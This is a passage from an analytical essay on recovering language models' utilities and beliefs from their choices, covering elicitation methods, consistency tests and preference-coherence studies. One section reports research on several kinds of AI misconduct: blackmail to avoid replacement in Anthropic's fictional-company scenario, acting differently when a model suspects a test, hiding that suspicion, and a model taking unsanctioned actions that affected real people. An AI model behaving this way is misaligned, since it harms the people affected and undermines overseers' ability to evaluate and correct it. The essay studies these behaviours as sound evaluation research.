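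The model's belief about the event must stay the same from one question to the next. If the agent in the top row of the table lowered its probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first question, its x2 would be $225 instead of $196, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that $144 lies halfway in utility between $100 and $225. This is a risk with language models, whose reported probabilities of illness shifted when Yamin and colleagues added a list of costs to the prompt. An event unrelated to the stakes should be safer than one the model might try to guess from them. The analyst can also say only that the event will "probably" happen. The model can attach any probability to that word, provided it attaches the same one each time.

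The method still works, with one limit, if the model values outcomes differently in different states. Every *x* is a prize for the same event, so if money is worth more to the agent when it rains, the sums are still equally spaced by their value in the rain. But the method can't compare a gap in value when it rains with a gap when it is dry. The cost ratio in the diagnosis case requires this kind of comparison between states, since a miss can happen only if the patient is ill, and a false alarm only if the patient is healthy. Using the patient's illness as the event would therefore not give the cost ratio.

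An analyst could get around this by describing a hospital's errors over a month and letting an unrelated event, such as a foreign election, decide which errors occur. Suppose the model's choices between certain outcomes show that it treats six false alarms as equal to one miss. A miss is then six times as bad as one false alarm only if each additional false alarm is as bad as the first. Trade-off questions can check this. If they show that going from 0 to 1 false alarms is as bad as going from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 6, then six false alarms, and therefore one miss, are only three times as bad as one false alarm. The calculation doesn't use any patient's risk, but the answers concern errors described in a prompt, not a diagnosis the model has to make from a record.

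Finally, the method needs precise points of indifference, which are hard to get from a noisy chooser. Suppose the agent in the top row chooses by the logit formula and would be indifferent at $144. If it is offered $150, it takes the offer about 53% of the time, and an analyst would need roughly 1,000 answers to tell that apart from an even split. With an open-weight model, the analyst can instead read the scores for "A" and "B" and find the dollar amount at which they are equal, after averaging over both orders to remove the position bias that Buchanan and Foster found.

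Errors also build up, because each answer becomes part of the next question. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that if the errors are independent and equally large, the ninth sum will be about three times as uncertain as the first. They suggest checking the sequence with another pair of reference outcomes, or working down from the top. These checks would take little effort with a language model, but they might not reveal that it was using a rule of thumb. Sixteen of Wakker and Deneffe's participants added the same amount at every step, which could mean that each extra year or mark was worth the same to them, or that adding a constant was the easiest way to answer.

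In the lottery experiments, most models preferred an urn with known contents to one with unknown contents. The trade-off method could also help explain this preference. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) extended the method to test whether people's utilities are the same under known and unknown odds. The same test on a language model would show whether leaving the odds unstated changes the model's utilities or only the weight it gives to the event.

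### Does any single belief fit?

Both methods assume that the model has a stable belief about the event. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) gives a way to test this assumption without assuming any particular belief or utility function.

The agent divides a budget between two claims, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. It does this twice, with different prices and a larger budget the second time.

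| Price of $1 if it rains | Price of $1 if dry | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 30 cents | $3 if it rains, $2 if dry |
| 30 cents | 60 cents | $4 if it rains, $6 if dry |

At the prices in the top row, the agent chose to have more money if it rained than if it stayed dry, even though rain claims cost twice as much. Assuming extra money is worth less the more the agent has, this choice makes sense only if the agent thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the choice in the bottom row makes sense only if the agent thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single belief fits both choices.

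In symbols, let u′(x) be the value of one more dollar to someone who has *x*. An agent that spends its budget well gets the same expected utility from the last cent spent on each claim, so in the top row

p(rain) × u′(3) ÷ [p(dry) × u′(2)] = 60/30

and in the bottom row

p(dry) × u′(6) ÷ [p(rain) × u′(4)] = 60/30

When we multiply the two equations, the probabilities cancel:

[u′(3) ÷ u′(2)] × [u′(6) ÷ u′(4)] = 4

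With diminishing returns, neither bracket can exceed 1, so their product can't be 4.

Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this to any number of states and purchases. It requires the product of the price ratios to be at most 1 in every chain of comparisons where the beliefs and the value of money at each budget cancel. They prove that choices satisfy the axiom exactly when one belief and one utility function with diminishing returns can explain them all, and that a computer can check this efficiently.

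These two purchases satisfy GARP, the test of ordinary consistency, because the agent could not have afforded the second bundle when it bought the first. They also satisfy a weaker version of the axiom that Echenique and Saito give for agents whose utility varies with the state. An analyst could test a model's choices against both versions. If the choices fail only the stricter version, the model may value money differently when it rains. If they fail both, state-dependent utility can't explain them either.

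Even when an agent passes the test, many beliefs and utilities may fit its purchases. Echenique and Saito show that in some situations the test can't distinguish an agent with one belief from an agent that considers a range of beliefs and judges each option by the least favourable one. The test also covers only money and only agents with diminishing returns, so it can't measure how bad a model considers a missed illness. But it can show whether a model chooses as if it held any fixed probability, which the assumed-probability method takes for granted.

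### Andrews's proposal for language models

In August 2026, Andrews proposed running this test on language models. The analyst would assign a model a fixed role, describe the possible states, and repeatedly have it divide a budget among claims offered at various prices. He argues that language models suit such tests better than people do because researchers can generate problems and collect answers cheaply and in large numbers.

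A model could fail through one trivial slip, so Andrews also devised a measure of how badly it fails. Under this measure, one payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor *e*. The score is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the contradiction depends on $3 being more than $2 and $6 being more than $4. Multiplying the larger payoffs by 2/3 makes them equal to the smaller ones, so the contradiction disappears and the score is 2/3. A fully consistent agent scores 1. An earlier measure, by Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Saito, is based on how much the agent's beliefs would have to change between purchases. Andrews prefers his own for training models because it varies smoothly with the amounts the models buy.

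Andrews found no test of this kind on language models when he wrote, and none seems to have appeared since. Economists have run such tests on people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses portfolio choices with three possible states. Participants knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two. This design lets researchers compare expected utility with theories in which people dislike unknown odds. It would suit language models well, because a strong preference for known odds could make a model fail the ordinary test even if its choices followed a clear rule.

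For models that pass, Andrews suggests working out every combination of beliefs and utilities that fits their choices. This is more honest than reporting one cost ratio from one assumed probability. An analyst can do something similar with the diagnosis data already available.

### When a belief is known only within limits

Suppose a model switches from diagnosing health to diagnosing illness at a certain point, and the analyst is confident only that the model assigns patients at that point a risk of illness, p, between 0.1 and 0.4. The switch implies that the model treats a missed illness as (1 − p) ÷ p times as bad as a false alarm, which is between 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as bad. That range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the model treats the two errors as equally bad.

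A given amount of uncertainty about a probability widens the range of possible cost ratios most when the probability is low. A belief between 0.05 and 0.15 allows ratios from 5.7 to 19, while one between 0.35 and 0.45 allows only 1.2 to 1.9. Estimating cost ratios for rare illnesses therefore requires especially good information about beliefs.

The same approach works for costs fitted to noisy choices. In the earlier example, reported probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 for two groups of patients gave a cost ratio of 2. If each belief may differ from its report by up to 0.1, the ratio can range from 1.3 (beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7) to 3.3 (beliefs of 0.1 and 0.5).

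Sometimes the limits are too wide to answer the main question. In the contract example, the model looked cautious with a threshold of 0.65 and reckless with one of 0.45, so an analyst who knows only that the belief lies between them can't tell whether the model is cautious or reckless.

Portfolio choices can also put limits on a model's probabilities, assuming diminishing returns and money that is worth the same in any weather. If the model buys more rain dollars than dry dollars when the two cost the same, its probability of rain must be at least 1/2. If it buys more dry dollars when rain dollars cost three times as much, its probability of rain must be at most 3/4, which makes rain three times as likely as dry weather.

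An analyst can often learn more about a change in the cost ratio than about its level. Suppose a model misjudges every patient's odds of illness by the same unknown factor, and a new prompt moves its switching point from a true risk of 1/5 to a true risk of 1/3. The true odds at the switching point have doubled, from 1:4 to 1:2. The odds the model assigns have also doubled, whatever the factor is, so the cost ratio has halved. This assumes the prompt didn't also change the factor. That is a strong assumption, because giving models a probability in the clinical experiments seemed to change how they weighed the errors.

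### Predicting an agent with hidden beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the reverse problem, in which the analyst knows what an agent is trying to maximise but not how it thinks the world works. They assume the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in a familiar setting, and ask what the analyst could predict about its choices in a new one.

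In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call the old and the new. So far, 40% of patients have had a certain blood pressure, and among them the new treatment worked for everyone and the old one for half. Another drug now brings all patients to that blood pressure. Nothing has changed for the 40%, so giving them the new treatment instead of the old one helps an extra 20% of all patients. For the other 60%, the data don't show how they would respond at their new blood pressure. The system might believe the new treatment would work for all of them and the old one for none, or the opposite. Its estimate of the new treatment's advantage could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the analyst can't predict its choice.

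More experience of the relevant situation can make the choice predictable. If over two-thirds of patients had already had that level of blood pressure and responded in the same way, the advantage would be positive under every belief that fits the data, and the analyst could predict the new treatment. But if the system learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour is consistent with any choice.

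The range grows as the assumptions weaken. When Bellot and colleagues let the system's beliefs about the familiar setting be slightly wrong, the range widened to −0.55 to 0.88. They then assumed that the system was pursuing its own idea of health instead of the measured one, and that the two agreed in at least 90% of the cases where the patient measured as healthy. This gave a range of −0.64 to 0.82. If the link between the system's idea of health and the measured one is unknown, the range covers every possible value, and behaviour in the familiar setting gives no information about behaviour in the new one.

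This last case is closest to that of a language model whose beliefs and utilities are both hidden. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates agents' preferences together with how they plan and how consistently they choose. It similarly warns that in games where agents have to anticipate one another, inaccurate expectations could distort the inferred preferences.

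However, even loose limits on beliefs can support some predictions. If a hospital gives accurate risks to the model with a cost ratio between 1.5 and 9, and that ratio stays the same, the model will switch from diagnosing health to diagnosing illness at a true risk somewhere between 10% and 40%. The hospital can therefore predict the model's diagnoses for patients below 10% or above 40%, but not for those in between.

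## What if the model suspects that the choice is a test?

The hospital's prediction is based on decisions the model made in a study. If the model suspected that the patients in the study were invented, it may decide differently about patients it believes are real.

Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to a scenario's being real. Suppose a harmful act, such as leaking a confidential file, is worth 3 to the model if the scenario is real and −1 if it is a test, while refusing is worth 0. The expected utility of leaking is

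3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

so the model leaks the file only when *q* is above 0.25. A second model values the leak at −2 either way and never does it. At *q* = 0.2 both refuse, and their choices can't show which of them would leak a real file.

Noise in the models' choices helps only partly. Under the logit formula, the first model would leak the file in 45% of runs at *q* = 0.2 and the second in 12%, so an analyst could tell them apart. But the analyst could not tell the first from a third model that values the leak at −0.2 whether or not the scenario is real.

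| Probability that the scenario is real | Leaks if worth 3 when real, −1 in a test | Leaks if worth −0.2 either way | Leaks if worth −2 either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 45% | 12% |

Ordinary decisions can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a model treats a missed illness as 4 times as bad as a false alarm in a real clinic, but expects the graders of a test to penalise a missed illness 10 times as heavily as a false alarm. At *q* = 0.5, it will act as if a missed illness were 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 times as bad. If it thinks that nothing is at stake in a test, the ratio stays at 4, because *q* scales both errors equally. Stating the risk of illness in the prompt doesn't remove the problem, because the model can doubt the whole prompt.

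### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and will replace it with another system that afternoon. The researchers wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when it had a goal that the company was abandoning, and in 86% when it had no such goal.

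The researchers then told the model in the prompt that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and instructed it to deliberate about which before proceeding. Across 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 called the scenario real in 21.4% and an evaluation in 64.8%, and reached no conclusion in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it called the scenario real, but in only 6.5% of those where it called it an evaluation.

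The gap is large, but the researchers didn't choose which runs would end in which conclusion, so something else may have produced both the conclusion and the behaviour. Perhaps the model reads the emails more carefully in some runs. A careful reading might lead it to notice that an affair and a shutdown on the same afternoon is a suspicious coincidence, and also to think more about why blackmail is wrong. It would then call the scenario a test and refrain from blackmail, but changing only its belief that the scenario is a test wouldn't change its behaviour. Or the model may lean towards blackmail first and then write down a view of the situation that fits. Anthropic itself warns that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

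The notice is better evidence in one respect, because the researchers chose which runs contained it. Even if the model blackmailed the executive in every run without a conclusion, the overall rate was at most 30% with the notice, compared with at least 86% without it. Anthropic suggests that the model normally assumes its situation is real and considers that it might be a test only when prompted to. The numbers fit that explanation, but a notice like this may also remind the model to behave well, whatever it concludes.

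Even if the stated conclusions reflect the belief behind the choice, we need numbers for *q* to work out the utilities. If "real" means a *q* of 1 and "evaluation" means 0, the logit formula gives blackmail a value of 0.2 in a real deployment, which is close to indifference, and −2.7 in a test. If the model is less sure, and the two conclusions mean 0.7 and 0.3, the values become 2.4 and −4.8. A model certain of being in a real deployment would then blackmail the executive in 91% of runs, instead of the 55% implied by the first pair of numbers.

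### Suspicion in newer models

Models were already saying more often in 2025 that they might be in a test. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports later tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That figure is not an estimate of *q*, because a model could raise the possibility every time whether it thought a test was 5% or 95% likely.

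Anthropic's own report on Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, gives a lower figure for a different measure, the share of audit transcripts judged to show that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Transcripts that score 6 or more count toward the share.

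cheema's complaint is that the report says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. It is a fair one. A model that suspects a test might turn down a bribe it would otherwise take, or it might just skip a courtesy email that nobody will read. Both would count towards the 43%, but only the first would change our view of its values much.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about a case of this kind. Both investigated a security incident involving the older Claude Mythos 5 and found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the dispute as being over whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. In the file example, better training would turn the first model into the second, while greater awareness would lower *q* and leave the model's utilities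 unchanged. The same doubt applies to the substantial progress that Anthropic has reported on its original blackmail tests, since later models may recognise such a famous scenario.

### Experiments that change the belief

To separate these explanations, researchers can try to change the model's belief about whether the scenario is real without changing its values. If an act is worth *r* when the scenario is real and *t* in a test, and the model assigns probability *q* to the scenario being real, the act's expected utility is t + q × (r − t). Changing *q* therefore changes the expected utility in proportion to the gap between *r* and *t*, and has no effect if the two are equal.

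The simplest way to measure the effect of this suspicion is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a honeypot, a task built to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

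peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The small change in Fable 5.1 also has more than one explanation. It may value cheating about equally in tests and in real work, or it may have been so sure of a test already that the line told it nothing new. And the large change in Fable 5.2 could partly be obedience, if the model took the line as a hint to behave.

A similar effect appears in tasks that are less obviously about the model's values. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold or, in other runs, below it. Most models showed some bias towards the good cause, although the user had asked for accuracy. Telling models that they were being tested greatly reduced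 this kind of bias.

Researchers have also changed models' internal activity without changing the prompt. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. It also describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing an internal feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. These results are hard to explain as the model following a hint in the prompt. But the intervention may change more than *q*, because a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content may also be worse at noticing harmful requests.

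Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if they think there will be no real consequences. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), presenting requests as hypothetical turned refusals into compliance about twice as often as it turned compliance into refusals. Suppose leaking the file is worth −2 to a model if the scenario is real and 1 if it is a test, perhaps because finishing the task earns marks. It then leaks the file when *q* is below 1/3, and an analyst who assumed it believed the scenario was real would think it more dangerous than it is. So we can't correct for suspicion by assuming that every model behaves better in tests.

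### Mentioning a test without acting on the thought

A model may also write that a scenario looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway. If so, counting such remarks overstates the problem. Some evaluators give these remarks a lot of weight. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about testing so often.

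The Mythos 5 incident gives this reading some support. UK AISI had asked the model, which had access to the real internet, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its reasoning about simulation may therefore have been an excuse that had little influence on the attack. Alternatively, the direct question may have prompted an answer that played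 no part in the attack, which is the familiar problem with reported beliefs.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sound advice for judging whether a model is safe, since a mistaken belief that the victims are simulated doesn't protect them. It helps less with estimating the model's utilities, because a model that chooses sensibly and attacks must give the attack a positive value either in reality or in a test, and the attack doesn't show which.

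A model can also act on a suspicion that it is being tested without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write more type hints (optional labels in computer code) when a task looked like a test. They then regenerated the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The gap in type hint use between test-like and ordinary tasks was still 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one. The presence or absence of remarks about testing is therefore a poor guide to whether the suspicion affected a model's choice.

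### Realistic scenarios, direct questions and ordinary use

Making scenarios more realistic should raise *q*, which helps even if *q* stays below 1. In the diagnosis example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower the inferred cost ratio from 7 to 4.6, close to the true ratio of 4. This approach assumes that what looks realistic to the researcher also looks realistic to the model. UK AISI checks this by asking models to tell evaluations from records of its own staff's everyday use of Claude Code, a programming assistant. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes this check and treats the realism of the task separately from that of its surroundings, such as the replies of users and software.

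Making the task plausible may be harder than making the scenario realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. This is a problem for studies of values, because the most revealing choices are often rare ones. For example, an assistant is unlikely to discover an affair and its own replacement on the same day, however realistic the company's emails are.

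An analyst could instead ask the model how likely the scenario is to be real, and use the answer as *q* in the equation. As with any reported probability, this assumes that the model acts on the number it gives. It also assumes that asking doesn't change the number, which is doubtful given the effect of Anthropic's notice.

A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so reading its reasoning can miss the suspicion. Heidari and colleagues trained probes on six open-weight models to tell evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model scored the evaluation prompt higher more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs contained no sign that it was aware of being evaluated, and the correlation between the probe's signal and the written signs never exceeded 0.19. The full reasoning of many commercial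 models isn't available, so *Propensity Inference* (2026) analyzed written signs of suspicion in only some of the models it tested.

A model's values may also distort its answer. Betley and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. Similarly, a model that prefers to seem unsuspecting could give too low an estimate of *q*. An analyst who used that estimate to infer the model's values would be relying on a number those values had already influenced.

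An analyst can avoid invented scenarios by studying choices from ordinary use, but then has to assume that the model believes ordinary use is real and that the choices of interest come up often enough. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved as models did in the company's blackmail scenario. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic built the scenario to leave no acceptable way out, and real situations usually have one.

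Diagnoses are common enough that a hospital could compare the model's decisions about patients in the clinic with its decisions about similar records in a study. Suppose its risk estimates are accurate in both settings, but it diagnoses illness when the risk is at least 20% in the study and at least 30% in the clinic. Its choices then imply that missing an illness is 4 times as bad as a false alarm in the study, but only 2.3 times as bad in the clinic. The hospital should plan with the clinic figure. If the two thresholds match, either suspicion makes no difference to these decisions or the model is equally suspicious in both settings.

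## Do the recovered utilities hold across wordings and tasks?

A model's threshold might differ between a study and a clinic because the model suspects a test, because the question is worded differently, or because the two settings ask for different kinds of decision. To use a utility function outside the experiment that produced it, an analyst needs it to stay much the same when someone rewords the questions, to predict new choices of the same kind, and to predict what the model does in other tasks, such as advising a user or playing a game.

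An estimate can predict new choices of the same kind without holding across wordings or tasks. Suppose an analyst fits a cost ratio of 4 to a model's diagnoses. That ratio might predict further diagnoses from the same prompt almost perfectly. But the fitted ratio might fall to 2 when the prompt presents the record as a paragraph instead of a list, and it might be useless for predicting which patients the model would send for a scan. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* predict choices on held-out pairs with high accuracy, but this is evidence only about new choices of the same kind.

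### Strong and weak preferences

Some of a model's preferences are about how the options are presented rather than what they contain. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models picked one of four meaningless codes, ZK, MP, RV and QT, listed in varying order. In all 50 requests, Grok 3 picked the first code. A version of Cohere's Command picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list.

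Averaging over both orders cancels a position bias like Grok's, but it would not cancel Command's preference for the label RV if one option kept that label throughout a study. Buchanan and Foster found that models treat identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions change, and they take this as a limit on what their estimates mean.

Models' choices also depend on the setting. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt hinted at pleasure as when it hinted at practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised the share of premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account raised it by 36%. The gift card effect is smaller but harder to reconcile with a stable utility function. Someone with perfectly steady tastes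 might want a better product for a treat, but a gift card changes neither the product nor the occasion. However, money that can only be spent in one shop may be worth a little less to its owner.

Nottingham's *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions* discusses Daniel Paleka's distinction between strong and weak preferences. Strong preferences persist across reasonable changes in context, wording and framing. Weak preferences are tendencies that appear in the average of many trials but flip under different conditions.

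A utility fitted to pooled answers can hide differences between wordings. Suppose a model picks *x* over *y* 90% of the time with one wording and 30% of the time with another. If the analyst uses both wordings equally often and pools the answers, the model picks *x* 60% of the time, and the logit formula gives *x* a utility advantage of 0.4. Calculated separately, the advantage is 2.2 with the first wording and −0.8 with the second. A model that picked *x* 60% of the time with either wording would produce the same pooled figure. Fitting each wording separately would distinguish the two models.

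Nottingham spent a year trying to extract models' utility functions and now doubts that they are a helpful way to think about models. Nottingham proposes instead to treat the text so far as a state and describe the model by its probabilities of moving to each possible next state. One argument for this is that models answer partly at random, but that is a weak objection to utility functions, since random utility models were built for agents that do so. The flips are a stronger objection. Still, a utility function can tell an analyst what to expect in a state that nobody has tried, if the preference behind it is strong, while a list of what the model does in each state would not.

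### Improving one of the options

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences extend to altered versions of the same outcomes. A model that prefers *x* to *y* should also prefer an improved *x* to *y*.

They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write six variations of each, three worse and three better, by changing a single property. Each outcome and its variations formed a seven-tier ladder. The instructions to Claude gave the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent. They left out outcomes that differ only in quantity, such as sums of money, and policies that a government either adopts or doesn't.

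GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, after human reviewers had flagged 35 for revision. A ladder survived if GPT-5.5 preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons, put the shuffled tiers in exactly the right order, and found no strong evidence that the steps changed anything besides the chosen property. One hundred ladders survived. The last test was lenient because inconclusive results counted as passes. Only nine of the 146 ladders clearly passed it, and another 115 had inconclusive results.

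Each model compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair and ten times in each order. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, and a coherent model's should never fall as the tiers improve:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

The main score is the share of a model's 3,000 such curves that never dip. A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 fails because the fifth rate is slightly below the fourth.

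Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, Nemotron 3 Super, GLM-4.5 Hybrid and three sizes of GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. The other four were Mistral Small, Ministral 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and the base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text. On average, 59.5% of curves had no dip. The share ranged from 10.1% for the GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

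The models could tell which tiers were better, picking the higher one in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two tiers of the same ladder. So a model could prefer tier 5 to tier 4 and still choose tier 4 more often against the same third statement. Hidden beliefs don't explain this, because if the beliefs behind a statement's value stay fixed, so does the value, and the better statement should do at least as well against any rival, apart from small effects of uneven noise.

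The score counts a dip from 0.50 to 0.48 the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.10, so Ajayi and colleagues looked for weaker signs of order. They found a statistically reliable upward trend in 77.2% of the curves. A regression that used the tier also predicted held-out choices well. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement and one in which it didn't, the regression ranked them correctly about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the tiers. The models respond to how good an option is, but they don't keep the tiers in a consistent order against outside options.

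These findings leave much of *Utility Engineering* unchallenged. Ajayi and colleagues did not repeat its tests for cycles among a fixed set of outcomes, and their regression confirms that models' choices are predictable. But their findings weaken the inference from good predictions to a full set of ordered values. The GLM-4.5 base model is the clearest example. The tier improved predictions of its choices on 99% of the ladders, yet nine in ten of its curves contained a dip.

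The results also count against the claim in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that "Structured preferences emerge with scale". Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1% and the larger GPT-5.4 only 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. However, three sizes of one family are weak evidence about scale, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by contrast, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose, and their coherence rose with capability.

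Letting the models reason first raised the score in five of the six models tested both ways.

| Model | Curves without a dip: no reasoning → reasoning | Curves with a reliable upward trend: no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
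| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than size, and this holds within the GPT-5.4 family, where the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. But the last column shows that reasoning also made upward trends rarer in all six models. If a model picks the ladder's statement every time at all seven tiers, its curve is flat and counts as coherent because it has no dips. That is correct if even the worst tier beats the rival statement, but a model that ignored the tiers would also count as coherent. Some of the gain from reasoning therefore probably comes from flatter curves rather than a better ordering of the tiers. Opus 4.6, which has the highest score, also had notably flat curves.

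The scores varied by subject. With reasoning, 89% of curves about life and species had no dip, but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are sharper on freedom and religion. That is plausible, but there were only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

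Some evidence about combining outcomes is more favourable. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* reports that a model's rating of a sequence of two tasks correlates with the sum of its ratings for each task alone, as one would expect if each task had its own value.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet ask a higher price for the large one. A preregistered experiment found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5.

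To see why this matters for utilities, take an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of $1,200. Both are worth $240 on average. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $1,200 at 1. An agent that chooses the safer gamble must have

0.8 × u($300) > 0.2 × 1

so the utility of $300 is above 0.25. Now ask the agent for the lowest price at which it would sell each gamble. A price is a sure sum that is as good as the gamble, so the price of the safer gamble has a utility of 0.8 × u($300) and the price of the riskier one has a utility of 0.2. If the agent puts the higher price on the riskier gamble, then

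0.8 × u($300) < 0.2 × 1

and the utility of $300 is below 0.25. Since $300 is a quarter of $1,200, an analyst who uses the choices will conclude that the agent dislikes risk, and one who uses the prices will conclude that it likes risk.

The prompt states the odds, so the agent doesn't have to estimate them. Even if the agent treats an 80% or 20% chance as larger or smaller than it is, no utility function satisfies both inequalities, because one is still the reverse of the other whatever weights replace 0.8 and 0.2.

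The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, some with equal average winnings and some modestly favouring one side. The models made their choice and named each of the two prices in separate conversations. If *c* is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and *r* is the chance that a model prices it higher, with ties split evenly, then the rate of inconsistency is

c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × r

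For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59%.

| Main prompt format, average of four models | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| All inconsistencies | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
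| Least inconsistency possible, given the answers | 34.2% | 27.1% |

An agent that answered at random would also be inconsistent about half the time, so the totals alone prove little. But its inconsistencies would split evenly between the two directions, while about four in five of the models' inconsistencies went in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. The last row makes the largest possible allowance for noise by pairing choices and prices so that they agree as often as they can. Even then, more than a quarter conflict at the highest setting. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was simply better than the other.

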